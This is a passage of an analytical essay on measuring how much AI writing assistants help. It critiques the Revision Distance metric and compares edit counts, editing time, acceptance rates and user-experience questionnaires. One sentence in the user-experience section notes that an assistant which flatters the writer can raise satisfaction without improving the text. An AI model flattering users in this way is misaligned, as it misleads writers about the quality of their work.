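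Using one method throughout would not fix the comparison, because a percentage change also depends on where a scale starts. Ma and colleagues note that GPT-Score mostly falls between 85 and 95. If they subtracted 85 from every grade, the easy-task averages would become 5.56 and 3.63, and the 2% change would become 35%, even though the grades would contain the same information. They partly concede this, writing that a metric that starts at zero can show large relative changes for small differences.

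Researchers who evaluate search engines define discriminative power more strictly, as the ability to find statistically significant differences between pairs of systems (*A Meta-Evaluation of C/W/L/A Metrics*, 2023). This depends on both how far apart the systems score and how much the scores vary by chance. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) tested whether these two factors predict which language model benchmarks rank small models in the same order as larger models trained on the same data. The ratio of spread to noise, or chance variation, predicted this with a correlation of 0.79. Neither noise alone nor the relative spread of the scores, which is close to the percentage that Ma and colleagues calculate, predicted it.

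### The missing spread

Ma and colleagues give no standard deviations, confidence intervals or significance tests for any of these averages, so readers cannot calculate that ratio for Revision Distance. The omission is common. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) cites a finding that only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers report any statistics.

It is possible to work out how small the spread would have to be. Both writers attempted the same n tasks, so each task yields a difference between two counts. If those differences have a standard deviation of s, the average difference d is statistically distinguishable from zero, at the usual 95% level, when

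d > 1.96 × s / √n

For the easy task, writing emails, d = 0.41 and n = 147, so s has to be below about 2.5 edits. That is plausible for drafts that need around three edits each. For the hard task, writing academic paragraphs, d = 0.21 and n = 90, so s has to be below about 1.0. The edit counts for the two drafts of a paragraph would then have to be within one of each other roughly two-thirds of the time, which is unlikely when the average count is nearly four. So the result for emails may well be real, but the one for academic paragraphs could easily be due to chance.

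Ma and colleagues tested stability on only one text, which had a Revision Distance of 4. They made four versions of it, each with a few words replaced by near-synonyms, and GPT-4 returned 4, 4, 5 and 4 edits. They take this as a sign of stability, but the count changed for one of the four versions although the content had hardly changed, and one text is too few to show how often that happens.

Ma and colleagues also say that consistent instructions, splitting compound edits and a temperature of 0 make the metric reproducible. Their earlier preprint mentions neither the splitting nor the temperature, yet it contains the same four averages. Either they followed both steps from the start without describing them, or the published averages do not come from the procedure described in the final paper.

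### Expert ratings

For the academic paragraphs, Ma and colleagues also asked five AI specialists to grade a sample of 20 from both methods. The specialists gave 1 to 5 points each for content, structure and argument, and the researchers used the totals to sort the paragraphs into chosen and rejected. The chosen paragraphs needed 3.4 edits on average, compared with 3.9 for the rejected ones. All the other measures were slightly higher for the rejected paragraphs, including ROUGE-1 (32.50 against 30.92) and GPT-Score (87.7 against 87.4).

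These averages are the study's best evidence for Revision Distance, but an appendix shows that it agreed with the specialists in only 50% of individual cases. ROUGE and BERTScore each agreed in 40%, and GPT-Score in 60%. In another 20% of cases, the two paragraphs had the same Revision Distance, which happens easily when most counts are small whole numbers.

If there were 20 pairs, Revision Distance agreed with the specialists on 10, disagreed on 6 and tied on 4, while GPT-Score agreed on 12 and ROUGE on 8. Gaps of two pairs are too small to rank the measures, and counting each tie as half right would put Revision Distance level with GPT-Score. Ma and colleagues reject GPT-Score partly because its average scores for chosen and rejected paragraphs are so close, but it still agreed with the specialists most often.

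The rank correlation between Revision Distance and the specialists' grades was −0.38. It should be negative, since better texts should need fewer edits. The correlations for the other measures were near zero or slightly positive. It is unclear whether the sample was 20 paragraphs in total or 20 from each method, which would make 40. The approximate 95% interval is −0.62 to −0.08 with 40 paragraphs, but −0.70 to 0.07 with 20, which includes zero.

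Even at face value, a correlation of −0.38 is weak. Arawjo simulated studies that combine a few human ratings with many automatic ones, and suggests a rule of thumb based on the squared correlation between the two. An automatic judge is worth including if that square is at least 0.4, and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. The square of −0.38 is 0.14, which is below both thresholds.

### Agreement on 41 cases

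The test without reference texts used 41 writing tasks from UltraFeedback, a large collection of requests and model responses. Each task had a chosen and a rejected response. Ma and colleagues report that Revision Distance matched "human judgments" on 76% of the tasks, which must mean 31 of the 41.

A sample of 41 leaves a wide margin of error. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that the textbook formula for error bars tends to understate the uncertainty in samples this small, and recommends the Wilson interval as one alternative. For 31 of 41 (76%), the 95% Wilson interval runs from 61% to 86%. The metric clearly does better than chance, since coin flips would get 31 or more right only about once in 1,400 attempts. It is less clear that the metric beats a cruder rule. Always picking the longer response matched 65% of users' votes in the Chatbot Arena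 data that Chang and colleagues used, and 65% lies inside the interval. Ma and colleagues tried no other measure on the 41 cases, so a direct comparison isn't possible.

The judgments also came from GPT-4 rather than people. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023), who describe the collection in *UltraFeedback*, had GPT-4 rate every response for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Ma and colleagues cite a later version by Argilla, a data annotation company, which used the average of those four ratings to decide which response counted as chosen. Argilla had noticed that GPT-4 sometimes gave a response a separate overall score of 10 out of 10 alongside a highly negative written critique. Switching from the overall score to the average changed the chosen response in about half of all cases.

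So the 76% is how often GPT-4's lists of edits agree with GPT-4's grades. Those grades can stand in for people's opinions to some extent. When Cui and colleagues had three students compare 400 pairs of responses, GPT-4 agreed with a single student 59.7% of the time and with the majority 68.6%, compared with 33% for random answers. The students agreed with one another no more often than GPT-4 agreed with them. Still, a model's edits and grades probably reflect some of the same preferences, so a test against people's choices could have produced a lower figure.

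The reviser also had less information than the grader, because the prompt Ma and colleagues print for this test includes the draft but not the user's request. The reviser might therefore make hardly any edits to a fluent letter about the wrong subject.

### What the edits were about

Ma and colleagues sorted the edits to the academic paragraphs into three categories. Order edits change the sequence in which the text discusses the cited papers. Comparison edits add a discussion of how the papers agree or differ, and description edits lengthen or shorten the account of a single paper. The averages per paragraph were:

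| Kind of edit | Plain prompt | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Order | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Comparison | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Description | 2.29 | 2.36 |

Over the 90 paragraphs, chain-of-thought prompting reduced order edits and comparison edits by about 12 each, and increased description edits by about 6. Differences this small may be due to chance, but the table is still more useful to a developer than a single score. It shows that well over half of all the edits concern the description of individual papers, and that chain-of-thought prompting did not reduce them. A developer would know to work on how the assistant summarises a paper before working on how it arranges several.

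The total hides this information again because it weights every edit equally. Moving a citation takes seconds, whereas adding a comparison between two papers may require the writer to read both. Ma and colleagues list equal weighting among their study's limitations, along with the cost of GPT-4 and the need to test longer texts. They propose developing weights, which would also break ties. Equal weighting is a serious problem for a metric that is supposed to represent work. In a later test reported in *MindCopilot* (Fang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), Revision Distance tracked people's editing time less closely than plain Levenshtein distance did.

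### A model in the user's place

Unlike the older scores, Revision Distance provides a list of edits. A person can check each edit against the draft and discard the bad ones, and a writer could use the good ones as suggestions. Ma and colleagues did not test whether developers or writers find the lists helpful, but the examples they print are easy to follow.

The count measures the user's remaining work only if GPT-4 edits as the user would. Ma and colleagues state this as an assumption and support it with earlier research in which language models gave feedback similar to people's. They did not ask anyone to revise the drafts for comparison. Other researchers have since given the same editing task to both people and simulated users, as in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026).

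Matching edit counts would not confirm the assumption. Someone revising the paragraph on semantic similarity might keep the SICK test set, which GPT-4 would remove, and rewrite a sentence that GPT-4 had left alone. The counts would be the same, but a developer who followed GPT-4's list would remove something the writer wanted and leave the faulty sentence in place.

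## Editing effort: do fewer changes mean less work?

The number of edits is a good measure of work only if drafts that need fewer changes also take less time and thought to finish. Machine translation researchers have studied this longest, because many professional translators now spend their days correcting machine drafts, a job known as post-editing. They distinguish technical effort, the number of edits; cognitive effort, the mental work of finding errors and deciding how to correct them; and temporal effort, the total time spent on both. *Time Is Effort* (Vadehra, Saunders and colleagues, 2025) applies the same distinction to grammar checkers.

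Researchers can count edits and measure time directly, but they have to infer mental load from signs such as pauses. Long pauses tend to occur at passages that demand more thought, according to *Estimating post-editing effort* (2019).

The three kinds of effort often fall together. In *Assessing Post-editing Effort in the English-Hindi Direction* (2021), translators who corrected a machine's draft took 63% less time than when they translated from scratch, and pressed 59% fewer keys. They also paused 63% less often, though their average pause was 12% longer. But that experiment compared having a draft with having none. Developers usually compare two drafts, where the differences in effort are smaller and the three kinds can more easily change in different directions.

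### Human-targeted translation edit rate

Snover, Dorr and colleagues (2006), in *A Study of Translation Edit Rate with Targeted Human Annotation*, introduced the most widely used measure of post-editing effort. The translation edit rate (TER) compares a machine's output with a translation that someone made independently. For the human-targeted version, HTER, a person first edits the output until it is fluent and has the right meaning, and the program then compares the output with that corrected version:

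HTER = number of edits ÷ average number of words in the independent translations

An edit inserts, deletes or replaces one word, or moves a block of words. A move counts as one edit however long the block is and however far it goes.

In Snover and colleagues' example, the independent translation is "Saudi Arabia denied this week information published in the American New York Times", which has 13 words. The machine translation is "This week the Saudis denied information published in the New York Times". Turning it into the independent translation takes four edits: moving "this week", replacing both words of "the Saudis", and inserting "American". The TER is 4/13, or 31%. But the machine translation was already fluent and lacked only "American". An editor who inserts that word makes one edit, for an HTER of 1/13, or 8%.

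HTER agreed with people's judgements of translation quality better than BLEU did. But to get low counts, Snover and colleagues had to coach their editors on which changes the program counts, and each sentence took three to seven minutes. They explain that editors told simply to fix the text would do whatever was easiest, such as copying one of the independent translations, and the edit rate would be much higher. So even in the study that introduced HTER, the version with the fewest edits did not take the least effort.

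The number of changes also depends on the editor. *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026) reports that HTER was more than 10 points higher for language-technology experts than for people trained in translation. A likely reason is that translators learn post-editing guidelines and stick to them.

Editors' beliefs about a draft also affect how much they change it. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2025) paid 297 people with a background in computer science to edit abstracts of research papers, with a bonus if reviewers accepted the result. Some abstracts came from the papers and others from GPT-4o. Editors who did not know the source changed the human-written abstracts more than the GPT-4o ones. Editors who were told the source changed both kinds by similar amounts, mainly because they made fewer changes to the human-written ones. The abstracts were the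 same in both cases, so the number of edits depends on more than the draft.

### A wrong temperature and a misplaced paragraph

*MindCopilot* gives the example of an AI-drafted lab report that states the temperature of an experiment as 273 K when it was 298 K. Correcting the figure changes two characters, but the writer first has to suspect it is wrong and then look it up in the lab records. Cutting and pasting a misplaced 600-character paragraph takes seconds, yet it can raise the Levenshtein distance by as much as 1,200 (600 deletions and 600 insertions).

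HTER counts moving the paragraph as one edit, but correcting the temperature is also one edit, so the two corrections look equally hard. Revision Distance has the same problem because it counts a "reorder" as one edit. Two newer measures each address half of it. Compression distance treats moving text as little work, and knowledge-aware editing distance treats correcting facts as a lot of work.

Devatine and Abraham (2024), in *Assessing Human Editing Effort on LLM-Generated Texts via Compression-Based Edit Distance*, borrow a technique from file compression, the Lempel-Ziv (LZ) algorithm of 1977. The program reads a text from left to right and cuts it into pieces. Each piece is the longest string that has already occurred earlier in the text, and a character that has not occurred before is a piece by itself. Repetitive text therefore needs few pieces. If S is the original and T the edited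 version, the distance is

d(S → T) = LZ(S|T) − LZ(S)

where LZ(S) is the number of pieces in the original, and LZ(S|T) is the number in the original followed by a divider and the edited version. The distance is thus roughly the number of pieces it takes to build the new text out of the old one. Take the original "abcdef". The divider adds 1 to every distance, so the table leaves it out.

| Edited version | Pieces | Compression distance | Levenshtein distance |
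|---|---|---|---|
| abcdef (unchanged) | abcdef | 1 | 0 |
| defabc (halves swapped) | def, abc | 2 | 6 |
| abxdef (one letter replaced) | ab, x, def | 3 | 1 |

The program gives a smaller distance for swapping the halves than for replacing a letter, whereas Levenshtein distance ranks these edits the other way round. But the program still doesn't account for what the letters mean, so it would give about the same distance for correcting the temperature as for correcting a typing error of the same length.

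Knowledge-aware editing distance, which Fang and colleagues propose, tries to take the meaning into account. A language model receives the assistant's suggestion and the text the writer ended up with, lists the edits that lead from one to the other, and adds up their costs:

| What the edit involves | Points |
|---|---|
| Adding or changing a complex entity (a name, technical term, exact number or date that may need checking) | 3 |
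| Adding or changing a simple entity (an everyday noun or description) | 1 |
| Substantially rewording the text around the entities | 2 |
| Minor rewording | 1 |
| Rewording that leaves the meaning the same | 0 |

Correcting the temperature counts for 3 points. In the worked example that Fang and colleagues include in the model's instructions, changing "gel" to "polyacrylamide gel" also counts for 3, and rewriting the verbs counts for 2. A sixth point is for changing "protein" to "The protein", although the suggestion already began with "The protein". Fang and colleagues counted an edit that wasn't needed, so the model probably can too.

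The instructions allow only additions, deletions and modifications, so a moved paragraph would presumably count as a deletion and an addition, with 3 points for every technical term in it. This hardly matters for the suggestions Fang and colleagues study, which are a sentence or less, but it would matter a great deal for a whole report.

### Which measure predicts editing time?

Devatine and Abraham tested compression distance on 200 French accounting questions. Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from 2024, answered them without access to an expert's answers. Four people with accounting experience then each corrected all 200 responses using the expert's answers, producing 800 timed edits. Fang and colleagues used logs from CoAuthor, a public dataset of people writing with an AI assistant. The logs record how and when writers revised the assistant's suggestions. The table shows how strongly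 each measure correlated with editing time in the two tests. Similarity scores should have negative correlations, because texts that changed less should have taken less time to edit. METEOR is a similarity score that can also match synonyms.

| Measure | Accounting answers | CoAuthor suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge-aware editing distance | – | 0.69 |
| Levenshtein distance | 0.68 | 0.59 |
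| Compression distance | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| BLEU | −0.62 | −0.50 |
| ROUGE-L | −0.62 | −0.50 |
| BERTScore | −0.63 | −0.47 |
| METEOR | −0.59 | −0.36 |
| Revision Distance | – | 0.31 |

Revision Distance predicted people's editing time worst of the eight, behind even the similarity scores that Ma and colleagues wanted it to replace.

This result counts against Revision Distance, but the test did not suit it. Ma and colleagues designed the metric for whole drafts and told GPT-4 to ignore grammar and word choice, whereas the CoAuthor suggestions were short. Most short suggestions probably need at most one structural edit, and a measure that takes only two or three values can't track editing time closely. Fang and colleagues were also comparing their own measure with its competitors. A fair test would time people revising full emails or reports, which neither group did.

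Even the best correlation, 0.686, accounts for less than half of the variation in editing time (0.686² = 0.47). Fang and colleagues present their measure as one of mental effort, but they checked it only against time.

Compression distance has only a small advantage over Levenshtein unless the measurement accounts for passages the accountants could paste from the expert's answer. When Devatine and Abraham counted that answer as part of the original, so that a pasted passage became a single piece, the correlation rose to 0.81 for compression distance and fell to 0.59 for Levenshtein. The two distances did about equally well on a separate set of translations, which five professionals corrected in a tool without block operations. Both correlated strongly with the number of keystrokes (0.82 to 0.91 for individual translators), but less so with time (0.55 to 0.73).

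Vadehra and colleagues found much the same with professional editors, who corrected English sentences from two standard test sets for grammar checkers. The editors took 31 seconds on average to correct an original sentence and about 27 seconds to correct one that a grammar checker had already processed. The researchers then tried to predict the time from the number and kinds of edits and the length of the sentence. Predictions from their two best models both had a correlation of 0.565 with the actual times and were off by 16 and 19 seconds on average, more than half the time a typical sentence takes. Part of the difficulty is that editors spend time deciding whether a sentence needs correcting, even when they end up making no edits.

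Edit counts are a better guide to effort when drafts differ a lot in quality. In *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?*, Do, Mirani and colleagues (2026) asked 30 beginners to edit audio descriptions, the narration that tells blind viewers what a video shows. Some drafts came from a model with only a minimal prompt, and others from a system that followed professional guidelines. With the better, guideline-based drafts, the beginners made about 5 edits per video instead of 23 and finished in 14 minutes instead of 31. They also rated their workload lower, by 8 points out of 100 on easy videos and 12 on hard ones.

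The same drafts therefore needed less of all three kinds of effort, so a developer who had counted only edits would have picked the right system. But the developer would have overestimated the benefit, because edits fell by 77% and time by only 55%. More than half of the difference in edits came from deletions, mostly of descriptions that repeated a neighbouring one, which are quick to delete.

Editing time is also an imperfect measure of effort. The clock keeps running while the writer answers the phone, so researchers have to decide which pauses to discard. *QE4PE* (2025), a study of translators who edited with possible errors highlighted, left out pauses of more than five minutes. It also found that editing speed depended more on the individual translator than on the type of highlighting. An experiment that gives one assistant to fast writers and another to slow ones could easily make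 the wrong assistant look faster, so it is better to time the same people with both.

### Keystrokes saved and time saved

Developers of predictive text often count keystrokes, which are even easier to log than edits. For example, *Training-Free Token-Level Steering for LLM Personalized Co-Writing* (Mao, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes smaller edit distances and fewer keystrokes as a reduction in "human editing effort".

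Research on phone keyboards gives reason to doubt that fewer changes mean less work. Quinn and Zhai (2016), in *A Cost–Benefit Study of Text Entry Suggestion Interaction*, had people copy text on a mobile keyboard that always showed word suggestions, never showed them, or showed them only when they were likely enough to be right. The more readily the keyboard offered suggestions, the fewer keys people pressed and the more they liked it, but the slower they were on average. Reading a suggestion and deciding whether to use it can take longer than typing the rest of a short word. In an online experiment with 170 people, reported in *The Effects of Predictive Features of Mobile Keyboards on Text Entry Speed* (2020), word prediction saved 3.43 characters per phrase but added about two seconds.

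Whether fewer changes mean less work depends a lot on how hard typing is. Roy, Berlioux and colleagues found in *Typing Efficiency and Suggestion Accuracy Influence the Benefits and Adoption* that very accurate suggestions made people faster on phones and tablets, but not on desktop computers.

People who copy a text already know the next word, so a suggestion can save them only typing, while someone composing an email may also want ideas. Buschek, Zürn and Eiband (2021), in *The Impact of Multiple Parallel Phrase Suggestions on Email Input*, found that showing several phrases at once helped people with ideas, especially those writing in a second language, but made writing less efficient. Keystroke counts and writing times can't show whether a slower email is a worse result, because that depends on what the writer wanted from the assistant.

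Longer suggestions can save considerable time, if the results of Fang and colleagues hold up. Thirty people from universities and technology companies used four versions of a writing system, all running GPT-5.1. One version helped only on request, and the other three offered a continuation whenever the writer paused.

| Version | Editing time (minutes) | Suggestions accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Help on request | 46.4 | – |
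| Suggestions based on the text so far | 32.9 | 18.6 |
| Suggestions also based on earlier acceptances and rejections | 31.1 | 21.6 |
| Suggestions that adapt to the stage of writing | 31.3 | 27.9 |

Proactive suggestions saved about 14 minutes compared with help on request. Every version offered some help, so the study doesn't show how much time the assistant saved overall. Some of the saving probably came from switching windows less often, which people did about 16 times with help on request and 8 or 9 times with the proactive versions. Fang and colleagues report only averages for these figures, so the differences of less than two minutes among the three proactive versions could be due to chance.

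### What an acceptance rate measures

Between the last two versions in the table, the acceptance rate rose from 22% to 28% while editing time stayed flat. A team that judged its assistant by acceptance rate would have counted this as an improvement, even though it saved users no time.

One possible explanation is how the adaptive version times its suggestions. It waits longer before offering one early in a document, when writers reject more of them. Suppose a writer accepts 11 of 50 suggestions from the older version, and the new version offers the same 11 but holds back 10 that the writer would have rejected. The acceptance rate rises from 22% to 28%, even though the writer gets no more usable text. Writers may still welcome fewer interruptions, but the acceptance rate is an unreliable measure of help because it can rise when the assistant simply offers fewer suggestions.

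For tests without writers, Fang and colleagues built a simulated acceptance rate. A language model compares each suggestion with the passage the author actually wrote, and works through 17 checks in three stages:

1. Can the suggestion follow the text at all? The model rejects it if, for example, it repeats what the writer has just typed or switches to another language.
2. Does it fit the document? The model looks at format, level of detail, style and narrative perspective.
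3. Does it mean the right thing? The model compares the topic, the key names and figures, and the purpose of the passage.

Most checks can only reject a suggestion, and the first rejection ends the process. A few can accept it early, such as when more than half of it overlaps with the start of the author's text. Fang and colleagues argue that people also screen suggestions in stages, dismissing obvious failures before they consider the meaning. In one of their examples, the author wrote that X-ray diffraction had confirmed a crystal structure, but the assistant named scanning electron microscopy, which shows surfaces instead. That suggestion passes the first two stages and fails the third.

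On about 1,200 cases that experts had also judged, the staged measure agreed with them 69%, 81% or 82% of the time, depending on which language model applied it. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, was only 0.17, 0.15 and 0.25. The formula explains the gap:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

With GPT-5.1, observed agreement was 0.81 and kappa 0.15, so chance agreement must have been about 0.78. Chance agreement gets that high when GPT-5.1 and the experts both give one verdict, presumably "reject", in most cases. The 17 checks therefore did only about three percentage points better than chance. GPT-5.1 agreed slightly more with the experts (kappa 0.18) when it only scored how similar the two passages were in meaning.

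The simulation also has the same weakness as a reference text, because it rejects a suggestion that leaves out the author's key names and figures, even if the author would have preferred the new idea.

The model with the highest acceptance rate can also have the highest editing cost. Fang and colleagues ran four models on 1,688 points in 60 published articles. GPT-5.1 had the highest simulated acceptance rate, at 17.6% without the record of earlier responses and 19.6% with it. It also had the highest editing cost in both conditions, while Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest. Fang and colleagues write that using the record reduced editing effort, but editing cost fell for only two of the four models and rose for both Gemini models.

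### Few edits and low standards

A writer may leave a draft unchanged because it is good, or because it seems good enough that they stop looking for improvements. Psychologists call the influence of a starting point anchoring, and it affects editors in particular because the draft supplies wording they would otherwise have to choose. Do and colleagues saw this among their beginners, who sometimes built on the draft's phrasing when they should have replaced it, and left some subtle inaccuracies uncorrected. Writers can also keep a text without noticing that its meaning has drifted from what they intended.

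Even trained editors can leave errors in machine output. Snover and colleagues had a second group check the corrected translations without seeing the machine's version. The checkers changed another 0.63 words per sentence, mostly to fix small slips such as wrong tenses, and the average HTER went up. Snover and colleagues concluded that the first editors had "erred in favor of the system output".

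But a lightly edited text can be just as good. In the study by Hazra and colleagues, editors who didn't know the source of the abstracts made fewer changes to the AI-generated ones, partly because they found them more readable. Reviewers who also didn't know the source were no less likely to accept them, so more editing was probably unnecessary, at least by the reviewers' standards.

Researchers need to judge the finished text as well as the effort to tell whether writers did less work or accepted lower standards. In the English–Hindi study, the corrected drafts were about as good as translations from scratch, so lower standards are unlikely to explain the 63% saving in time. Fang and colleagues report no such comparison for their 30 writers, and some of the 14 minutes saved may have come from accepting sentences the writers would have phrased better themselves.

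## Measuring the writer's experience

Edit counts and time spent measure how much work a writer did, but not what the work was like. Someone may finish an email quickly but resent every suggestion, or enjoy a slow session because it produced a good idea. Logs give only indirect evidence of this, so researchers also have to ask writers about their experience.

### Effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction

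A common starting point is ISO 9241-11, a 1998 international standard on usability. It defines usability as the extent to which particular users in a particular context can achieve particular goals with effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction. *SPHERE* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) explains these three terms. Effectiveness is how accurately and completely people achieve their goals, without harmful side effects. Efficiency concerns the time, mental effort and other resources this takes. Satisfaction covers comfort and the positive attitudes and emotions that result from using the system.

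Under this definition, nobody can state how usable an assistant is without naming a user, a goal and a context, which are what loss and similarity scores leave out. Effectiveness and efficiency together amount to utility, while satisfaction belongs to user experience. Researchers usually break the experience down further:

| Part | Typical question to the writer | Closest ISO term |
|---|---|---|
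| Ease | Was it easy to write with the system? | Efficiency |
| Workload | How much mental effort did the task take? | Efficiency |
| Control | Did you decide what went into the text? | Satisfaction |
| Enjoyment | Did you enjoy the session? | Satisfaction |
| Ownership | Does the text feel like yours? | Satisfaction |
| Satisfaction with the result | Are you happy with what you wrote? | Satisfaction |
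| Willingness to reuse | Would you use the system again? | All three |

Control and ownership are easy to confuse. A writer who picks one of three finished drafts controls which one is sent, but may not feel that the work is their own. None of the questions measures effectiveness directly, because a writer can be happy with a letter that fails to persuade the landlord. An assistant that flatters the writer can also raise satisfaction without improving the text.

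Different parts of a writer's experience can move in opposite directions. Schmidt and Koch (2026) found this in *In-Browser Human-AI Co-Writing for Counterspeech*, a small study of replies to online hate speech. Ten people each wrote three replies unaided, then answered the same comments with a browser tool that offered three editable suggestions. They rated the tool on a standard questionnaire of eight adjective pairs, scored from −3 to 3. It averaged 2.2 on the four pairs about practical usefulness and 1.7 on the four about stimulation and novelty. But replies took an average of 3.88 minutes with the tool, 54% longer than the 2.52 minutes without it.

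Practice should have made the second round faster, so the tool probably did slow people down. The extra time may have been worth it, since the other participants rated the assisted replies higher on average, especially for empathy. A developer who measured only time would have rejected the tool, and one who used only the questionnaire would not have known it was slow. The ratings may be generous, though, because Schmidt and Koch recruited people they knew personally or professionally.

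### Eight kinds of measure

Lee and colleagues, who stressed the difference between a model and the system around it, also proposed a way of choosing measures. Their framework is called Human-AI Language-based Interaction Evaluation (HALIE). It starts from a record of what was on the screen at each step and what the user did next, and sorts measures by three distinctions:

- **Output or process:** the finished text, or the work of producing it.
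- **First-person or third-party:** the view of the person who used the system, or that of an outsider. Programs that analyse logs count as outsiders.
- **Quality or preference:** how good something is, or how much someone likes it.

Two options for each distinction make eight kinds of measure. Lee and colleagues applied the framework to five tasks, which supply an example of each:

| Target | Perspective | Quality | Preference |
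|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Third-party | Does a summary agree with the document? | Is a metaphor interesting to an outsider? |
| Output | First-person | Does the user think the summary agrees with it? | Is the user satisfied with the metaphors? |
| Process | Third-party | How many words did the user change? | How often did a crossword solver consult the assistant? |
| Process | First-person | Did the assistant help? | Did the user enjoy the session? |

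Standard benchmarks use only one of the eight, the third-party view of output quality. ROUGE, BERTScore and the usual LLM judge are all of this kind.

The categories overlap. Lee and colleagues treat frequent requests to the assistant as a sign of interest when people solve crosswords, but as a sign of effort when they write metaphors. The requests look the same in the log, and only the user knows whether making them was enjoyable.

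### Summaries and metaphors

Lee and colleagues tested four models that were current in 2022. TextDavinci and the much smaller TextBabbage were versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, Davinci was GPT-3 without that training, and Jumbo came from AI21 Labs. All four are long out of date, so their ranking is now only of historical interest, but the disagreements between the measures are still instructive.

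In one experiment, 39 people corrected machine-written summaries of news articles. Each session covered ten summaries, and each model had 20 sessions. Eighteen outside raters judged the uncorrected summaries of 100 articles.

| Model | Consistent with the article, outside raters (%) | Relevance, outside raters (1–5) | Words edited by users | Helpfulness, users (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextDavinci | 65 | 4.07 | 12.4 | 4.2 |
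| TextBabbage | 89 | 4.15 | 16.3 | 3.4 |
| Davinci | 57 | 3.70 | 14.2 | 3.8 |
| Jumbo | 56 | 3.80 | 15.1 | 3.3 |

The outside raters found TextBabbage's summaries the most consistent by a wide margin, yet users edited them most and found them less helpful than TextDavinci's. The difference between these two models was statistically significant for edits but not for helpfulness. Different standards are unlikely to explain the disagreement, because Lee and colleagues had told users to make the summaries consistent, relevant and coherent, the three qualities the outside raters judged.

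A more likely explanation is that TextBabbage copied from the article. The average word in its summaries belonged to a passage of about 16 words copied word for word, compared with four or five for the other models. A copied sentence can hardly contradict the article, but it may cover only part of the story. Users added an average of 12.5 words to TextBabbage's summaries and 7.4 to TextDavinci's, so they probably found more missing from TextBabbage's.

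The sessions also showed how the amount of editing changed over time, which ratings of single summaries could not. The system added each corrected summary to the prompt as an example for the next. Over the ten articles, users edited TextDavinci's summaries less and less, but TextBabbage's more and more. Lee and colleagues suggest that TextDavinci was better at learning from the examples what a user wanted. For someone who writes the same kind of text every day, that ability could matter more than the quality of the first draft.

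In the metaphor experiment, 32 people had ten minutes to write as many sentences as they could expressing a given metaphor, such as "time is money". They could ask for five suggestions at any point. Seven outside raters then judged how apt, specific and vivid the sentences were.

| Model | Helpfulness, users (1–5) | Satisfaction, users (1–5) | Willingness to reuse, users (1–5) | Overall quality, outside raters (%) |
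|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextDavinci | 4.21 | 4.42 | 4.42 | 78 |
| TextBabbage | 3.64 | 4.14 | 4.39 | 78 |
| Davinci | 4.17 | 4.33 | 4.61 | 88 |
| Jumbo | 4.13 | 4.40 | 4.47 | 84 |

Users rated TextDavinci the most helpful and were most satisfied with the sentences they wrote with it, but outside raters gave those sentences the joint-lowest ratings. None of these differences was statistically significant. TextDavinci's lead over Davinci in helpfulness is 0.04 points, with standard errors of about 0.2. The ten-point gap in the outside ratings is roughly 2.2 standard errors, which would be significant if Lee and colleagues had compared only two models, but their test adjusted for comparisons among four.

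They also report that satisfaction rose with helpfulness (a correlation of 0.95) and that willingness to reuse the assistant rose with ease (0.74). The second correlation suggests that a company that wants people to come back should work on ease first. However, calculating the correlations from the four models' averages gives exactly the same values, so each rests on only four data points.

### The same model in different systems

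In *ChatBench*, a newer study from outside writing, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) took 396 multiple-choice questions from a standard benchmark and had people answer them by talking to one of two models. How accurate the models were alone did not predict how accurate people were with their help, even though questions with right answers ought to be an easy case for prediction.

The closest recent experiments on writing keep the model fixed and change the system, so any score of the model alone stays the same. Fang and colleagues timed the writers who tried the four versions of their system and also gave them a questionnaire. The writers preferred all three proactive versions to the one that waited for a request. Editing times hardly differed among those three, but writers rated the two more adaptive ones best on workload and usefulness. If those ratings hold up in a larger sample, they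 show a benefit that editing times don't capture.

*CoWriter* (Amar, Lieber and colleagues, 2026) compared an ordinary chat window next to a shared document with CoWriter, a system that leads the writer through setting a goal, brainstorming, outlining, drafting and revising. At each stage CoWriter asks questions or offers choices, and a separate reviewer program comments on the draft without seeing the earlier conversation. Fourteen graduate students each wrote two blog posts of 750 to 1,000 words, one with each system, based on research papers and their own experience.

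The students felt more engaged with CoWriter, thought they had expressed their own views better, and felt more strongly that the post was theirs. Outside readers also rated these posts higher for storytelling and personal experience. The first-person and third-party measures agreed, and a benchmark of the model could not have produced either result. The cause of the improvement is less clear, because Amar and colleagues built the ordinary version by removing the guidance, the progress log and the reviewer from CoWriter all at once. Any of these may have made the difference.

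### How fast the text appears

A purely visual choice can affect what people think of a text. Zhou, Gallagher and Sterman (2025), in *Thoughtful, Confused, or Untrustworthy*, showed 297 people ten passages, each with an AI continuation displayed in one of five styles. They paired passages with styles at random, so real differences in quality should have evened out across the styles. Participants rated comfort and text quality from −2 to 2.

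| Display | Words per minute | Reading comfort | Quality of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 160 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Medium | 600 | 1.09 | 0.96 |
| Fast | 6,000 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Last letter first | 600 | −0.10 | 0.67 |
| Letters in random order | 600 | −0.31 | 0.61 |

Medium speed came first on both measures. Zhou and colleagues had predicted that display style would not affect judgements of quality, and its effect was small. It accounted for about 2% of the variation in quality ratings, compared with 19% of the variation in comfort ratings. Some participants commented that the slow text was more detailed or that the random display was more creative, although display style had nothing to do with the content.

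When users rate models whose words appear on screen as they arrive, some of the difference in ratings may come from one model producing text faster than another. Researchers can avoid this by displaying the text from both at the same pace. The effect might differ in real use, since the participants only imagined that they were writing. The three ordinary speeds also made no clear difference to whether people would use the tool.

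### Whose text is it?

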